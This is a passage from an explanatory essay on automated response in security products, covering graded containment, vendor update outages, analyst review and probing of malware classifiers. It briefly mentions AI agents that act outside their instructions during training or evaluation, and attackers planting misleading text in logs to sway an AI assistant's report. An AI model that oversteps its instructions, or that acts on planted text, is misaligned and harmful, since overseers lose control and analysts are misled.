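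Attackers can also make a detector confident that a harmless file is malicious, as somebody did with Microsoft's antivirus and a printer installer. A confident verdict of malicious or harmless is therefore weak grounds for drastic action if it comes from a model that reads only a file's contents. The product should base its confidence on evidence that the attacker can't easily control, such as what a program did after it started.

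Speed is a harder problem. At the same workshop, Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University said that cyber operations can be too fast for people to take part in each decision, so people may be left overseeing machines that act at their own pace. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a more recent NIST workshop similarly warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react. Waiting for approval while ransomware encrypts a file server also has serious consequences.

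A product can act quickly with less risk if its actions are easy to undo. Suppose an attack causes losses of 100 units a minute, a person needs 20 minutes to review an alert, and each minute the server is offline costs the company 10 units. Isolating the server during the review costs 200 units if the alert is false and prevents a loss of 2,000 if it is real. By the cost rule, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 200 ÷ 2,200, or about 9%. If isolation kept the server offline for eight hours, a false alarm would cost 4,800 units and the threshold would rise to about 71%.

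Some protections don't depend on a detector's verdict. Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs told the National Academies workshop about "macro controls", which limit the "blast radius" when a system is under attack. For example, if a web server has no network route to the payroll database, an attacker who deceives every detector on the web server still can't reach the payroll data from there.

### A graded response to one server process

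Suppose that one night an online shop's web server program starts a command interpreter for the first time. An attacker may have taken control of the program, or an administrator may have installed a new maintenance script. The table shows one way to respond. The time limits are examples, and each company would have to set its own.

| Action | Evidence required | How to undo it | Time limit | Harm if the process is legitimate |
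|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in more detail | One weak sign, such as the new command interpreter | Stop the extra logging | 24 hours | Storage, and possibly private data in the logs |
| Gather more evidence, for example by copying the program to a sandbox | One sign that no known maintenance task explains | Nothing to undo | 15 minutes | A slightly slower server |
| Restrict the process by blocking new outgoing connections and changes to system files | Two signs from independent sources | Lift the restriction, which takes seconds | 30 minutes, then a person decides | Some orders may fail |
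| Isolate the server from the network | Direct signs of harm, such as mass encryption of files | Reconnect it, which takes minutes | 60 minutes, then a person decides | The shop goes offline |
| Delete the program | Confirmed malware, a saved copy and a person's approval | Restore the copy or rebuild the server, which can take hours | No automatic deletion | The shop may stay offline for hours, and investigators may lose evidence |

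The product doesn't have to take these steps in order. If it detects the command interpreter encrypting the customer database, it should isolate the server immediately. If the interpreter only contacts an address that nobody in the company has used before, restricting its connections is enough while the product gathers more evidence. If the process is malicious, the restriction makes it harder for the attacker to send stolen data out or download more tools in the meantime.

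The product should isolate the server based on evidence from the server itself, such as files being encrypted. Anyone on the internet can send packets that resemble an attack, so if incoming traffic could trigger isolation, outsiders could shut down the shop. An attacker who can encrypt files on the server already controls part of it and gains less by triggering isolation.

Time limits can also help an attacker, who can wait for a 30-minute restriction to lapse and then continue. Without a limit, though, a false alarm at two in the morning may disrupt orders until the office opens and somebody lifts the restriction. When the limit expires, the product should therefore call whoever is on duty. If nobody answers, it could keep the restriction on the command interpreter but let the rest of the web server work normally. Extra logging can lapse safely if nothing else has happened.

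Deletion comes last because it adds little protection once the server is isolated. It can also remove evidence of how the attacker got in, and it is hard to reverse if the program turns out to be essential. Quarantine usually gives the same protection but keeps the file, moving it to a place where it can't run.

The product also needs a limit on how many machines it may isolate without approval. Isolating one server is a moderate action, but isolating 500 because of the same verdict could stop the whole company. A limit of five servers an hour would contain the damage from a faulty detector, but real ransomware can spread to more than five, and an attacker could use up the limit by triggering false alarms first. As a compromise, the product could keep restricting processes on further servers after it reaches the limit, but ask a person to approve isolating any more.

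### Two updates that disabled the computers they protected

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that misidentified svchost.exe, a Windows file that runs many system services, as a virus. The product removed or quarantined the file on computers running one version of Windows XP. Many of those computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update the same day, but computers without a connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

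The product misclassified svchost.exe, then took an action that was too drastic for the evidence. Every Windows computer has this file and can't work properly without it. A product should never remove such a file automatically because of one new detection rule. If the file looks infected, the product can alert an administrator and restrict the processes that behave suspiciously. Testing the update on a protected collection of essential files would have caught the mistake, if the collection had included files from the affected version of Windows.

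CrowdStrike's outage on 19 July 2024 looked similar to customers but had a different cause. The company sent its Windows agents a content update, a file that tells the agent what behaviour to look for. The new content required a 21st input value, but the agent supplied only 20, so it read memory outside the permitted area and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers.

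CrowdStrike's agent crashed while processing the detection instructions. It hadn't judged any harmless file to be malicious, so a higher threshold, a second detector or an analyst's approval of each verdict would have made no difference. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing at startup and couldn't receive the fix.

The outages show that Martinez's "consequence" has to include the effects on every machine that will act on the same decision. An update may look minor on one laptop, but a vendor's choice to send it to millions of computers at once is a high-consequence decision.

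#### Staged release

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of computers first, and to more only if those keep working. Starting with 1% of a fleet of ten million would limit the initial damage to 100,000 computers. CrowdStrike adopted staged deployment for this kind of content after the outage and gave customers more control over when they receive it. Customers could already choose to run an older version of the agent, but that choice hadn't covered content updates.

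The first group to receive an update must be large and varied enough to expose a fault. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, a random group of 1,000 has only a 63% chance of including an affected machine. A group of 5,000 raises the chance to over 99%. A vendor's own office computers are a poor substitute for a random group because their hardware and software are probably similar to one another.

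The vendor also has to count missing reports. A computer that crashes during startup can't report the crash, so a release system that waits for error messages may miss the failure. The system should expand the release only after computers have installed the update, restarted and reported that they are working.

Staging delays protection for everybody outside the first group. If the vendor waits an hour before expanding the release, new malware has an extra hour to infect the other 99% of customers. Vendors can reduce this risk by sending urgent detections more widely in alert-only mode, which limits the harm from a false positive. Alert-only mode wouldn't prevent a crash like CrowdStrike's, so even these updates need a short first stage.

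#### Rollback without a connection

Both outages left computers unable to download the repair. An agent can prepare by keeping its last working configuration on the computer. If Windows fails twice to start after an update, the agent's startup component can load the earlier configuration before it reads the new one. The vendor must test this mechanism separately, because it cannot help if the fault occurs before the recovery code runs.

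Attackers can also exploit rollback, because forcing a computer back to an old detector may let them run malware that only the new one catches. The agent should accept only recent configurations signed by the vendor, and report each rollback as a security event. A rollback on one computer should be investigated, but thousands within a few minutes probably mean the update is faulty.

### What human review adds

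Martinez's rule leaves the hardest decisions to people, so its value depends on how well people decide. Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that monitors alerts and investigates possible attacks. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres.

In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Even so, 18 agreed that detection and initial analysis need a human. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited people through senior contacts rather than at random, so the results reflect how these practitioners saw their work but don't measure how common the problems are across the industry.

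The interviews suggested that "false positive" covers two problems. A false alarm is an alert with no security-related event behind it. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For instance, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that the company still needs for an old system. Analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

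Retraining a model may reduce false alarms, but it can't establish that the finance department has permission to use old software. The company has to give the decision layer that information. An exemption for a benign trigger should apply only to the particular machine and behaviour, and should expire, because an attacker may later use the same old software to break in.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe a failure at the retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed detection tool found the malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. The researchers say this is not unusual, because false positives make most security centres wary of automated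 actions that could disrupt business.

Target's staff had reason to distrust automatic deletion after the McAfee outage three years earlier. But with deletion turned off, the product could only send more alerts. A reversible restriction could have limited the theft while somebody investigated, without letting the tool delete files.

#### Analysts working with AI

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), a newer field study, tested 12 analysts on real alarms from their own operations centre. They correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% is a rough estimate because the sample was small and came from one centre. The weak justifications are a concern for a decision layer that learns from analysts, because a verdict that is right for the wrong reason may not apply to the next alarm.

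AI tools can help by collecting the evidence. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent about 14 months in a university's operations centre. Two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant that searched logs, checked addresses against threat databases and drafted reports. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose whether to use it. When they did, they reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases.

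The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time on each case. They couldn't run a controlled experiment, so they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. The results are good evidence that analysts found the assistant useful, but they don't show that its conclusions were right, because a tired analyst can reuse a wrong report as easily as a correct one.

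The assistant could do limited damage because it could call only a fixed set of functions, all of which read data without changing anything. Banstola and colleagues argue that a failed run therefore only wastes an investigation. That is true of the assistant's own actions, but if an attacker plants misleading text in the logs and an analyst closes a real case because of the resulting report, the analyst misses an attack.

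People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. They may follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research, some of it from medicine, on ways to reduce this bias. Explanations can make people rely on a machine even more, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

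For the server process, the analyst could review the event records and choose between restricting and isolating the server before seeing the model's score and recommendation. If the analyst's choice differs from the recommendation, a second analyst could review the case. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse and for closing cases that involve important systems. On routine alerts, the extra work might just lengthen the queue.

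*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few researchers have measured how confidence scores affect analysts' decisions, especially when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. A survey of the wider field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible actions, but a weaker argument against a 20-minute isolation, which a person can review while it is in force.

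### Limiting and noticing probing

Vendors can make query-based attacks harder by returning less information. A public scanning service could give only "malicious", "not detected" or "needs further analysis", and omit the score and the name of the component that produced the result.

Coarse output alone is a weak defence. The 2020 attack by Demetrio and colleagues still worked well with only verdicts, using at most 30 queries per file, so a limit of 100 submissions per account per day wouldn't have stopped it. A much lower limit would inconvenience companies that check many attachments, and attackers could get around it by opening more accounts.

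Delaying the verdict slows each round of an attacker's search for a file that evades detection, and makes it harder for the attacker to tell which change mattered. A cloud service can delay answers about unfamiliar files from new accounts with little harm to other customers. An endpoint agent can't delay much when somebody is waiting for a program to start.

#### Looking for related submissions

The vendor should also log each query, including the file's features, the account, the time and the verdict. A series of related files with steadily falling scores is a sign of probing, even if each file looks unremarkable. The vendor should look for such series across all accounts, since an attacker can submit each version from a different one.

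Exact hashes can't link altered versions of a program, and whole-file similarity can fail too. If an attacker adds 1,000 KB of benign content to a 200 KB program, the original makes up only 17% of the new file. A better test measures how much of the old file appears in the new one, which is 100% in this example. Packing can defeat this test, so the vendor also has to compare what the programs do in a sandbox.

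Rashid and Such developed a detector of this kind for malware classifiers, *MalProtect* (2023), which combines several signs that a series of queries is an attack. They reported that it reduced the evasion rate of query-based attacks on Android and Windows classifiers by more than 80%. However, Feng and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) that attackers can adapt to such defences. Their attack first tested how similar queries had to be for the defence to match them, then made its queries different enough to avoid a match. Against recent defences for image classifiers, this raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. The same method may be harder to use on malware, where each query has to be a working file, but a vendor shouldn't assume that nobody is probing its classifier because its query records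 show no sign of an attack.

The risk of false positives also limits how severe the response can be. A software developer may submit dozens of nearly identical builds in a day, and a company may submit many copies of one document template. The vendor can leave the account open while it delays further verdicts, sends the files to a sandbox and asks an analyst to look at the series.

None of this works if the attacker tests an offline copy of the detector. If the product sends telemetry, the vendor can look for test machines like those in the laboratory Sophos found. An attacker can avoid this by blocking the telemetry, but then loses any verdicts that depend on the cloud.

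### Re-examining files that passed

A security product should treat a verdict of "not detected" as provisional. Vendors learn about new malware every day, so a file that passed on Monday may match a signature or score above the threshold by Friday. The product can recheck passed files after one day, one week and one month, and immediately when it receives evidence about a related file. It should start with files that passed after a series of similar submissions, because an attacker may have been changing the file until it evaded detection.

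Keeping every file would take a lot of storage and could violate customers' privacy. A vendor can keep each file's hash and features instead. The 2,568 numbers in Joyce and colleagues' feature list take about 10 KB at four bytes each. For a service that scans a million new files a day, a month of feature lists would take about 300 GB. A new model can rescore the files from these lists as long as it uses the same features.

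Saved features don't help if the original mistake happened at the sensing stage. If the parser missed a document's macro, the saved features omit it too, and a new model will repeat the error. The vendor therefore needs the original file when the parser failed or file-type checks disagreed. A hash can be enough if the customer's computer still has the file and can resubmit it.

When a recheck finds malware, deleting the file is only part of the response. The attacker may have had access for a month, so investigators need to know which computers opened the file, what it started and which accounts it used. Security teams therefore need to keep endpoint records for at least as long as they keep rechecking files.

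Rechecking can also cause a mass false alarm. If a new model flags 50,000 files that have run without trouble for weeks, a fault in the model is a likely cause. The product should apply the same limits on automatic action to these files as to new ones, and the vendor should examine a random sample before quarantining the rest.

### Official guidance and responsibility

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends human approval or policy-based checks before an AI system used in cyber defence changes a network or uses special privileges. It also recommends that human reviewers supplement automated analysis, and that organisations escalate an incident to analysts when AI has misclassified it. It advises organisations to decide in advance what would trigger a rollback of an AI component, arrange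 automatic failover to a trusted version of a model, and preserve inputs, outputs and chains of decisions.

These recommendations fit a graded response well. The draft allows policy-based checks as an alternative to human approval, so a company could authorise a short isolation in advance and still follow it. The recommendations don't specify how much confidence an action requires or how long it may last, so each organisation has to decide both.

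The profile is voluntary and unfinished. The public could comment on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later that year. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies are to use instead of "artificial intelligence" under a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

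ExecutiveGov also describes ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or evaluation. The practices weren't written for malware detectors, but a company can borrow the general advice, such as confirming containment before an agent resumes work. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-61, its main incident response guide, to AI.

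#### Who is responsible for a missed flaw

Vendors can't always fix a weakness in a model the way they would fix an ordinary software bug. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) explains that a fix may require expensive retraining, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs or be impossible. Vendors may therefore leave a known weakness in place and rely on other protections. This can be reasonable, but customers need to know about the weakness to judge whether their other defences cover it.

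US law doesn't clearly assign responsibility if an attacker then exploits the weakness. According to Musser and colleagues, the country has no comprehensive cybersecurity law that places clear duties on most companies. People can sue for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract, but courts almost never rule clearly on liability for security failings because of obstacles such as warranty disclaimers and disputes over whether the vendor owed a duty of care. The customer may have to bear the loss even when the vendor knew about the flaw.

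The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a company that exaggerates how robust its model is. It has brought many cases over poor protection of consumers' data, although Musser and colleagues note that the extent of its authority is uncertain. NIST's draft is voluntary, but the Mondaq legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark for reasonable care.

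Companies often hold the analyst who closes a case responsible, even if an AI assistant supplied the wrong information. That is fair only if the analyst had the evidence, time and authority to disagree. A record of the model version, the evidence on screen and the actions available would show whether the analyst made a careless decision or approved one they had no practical way to check.
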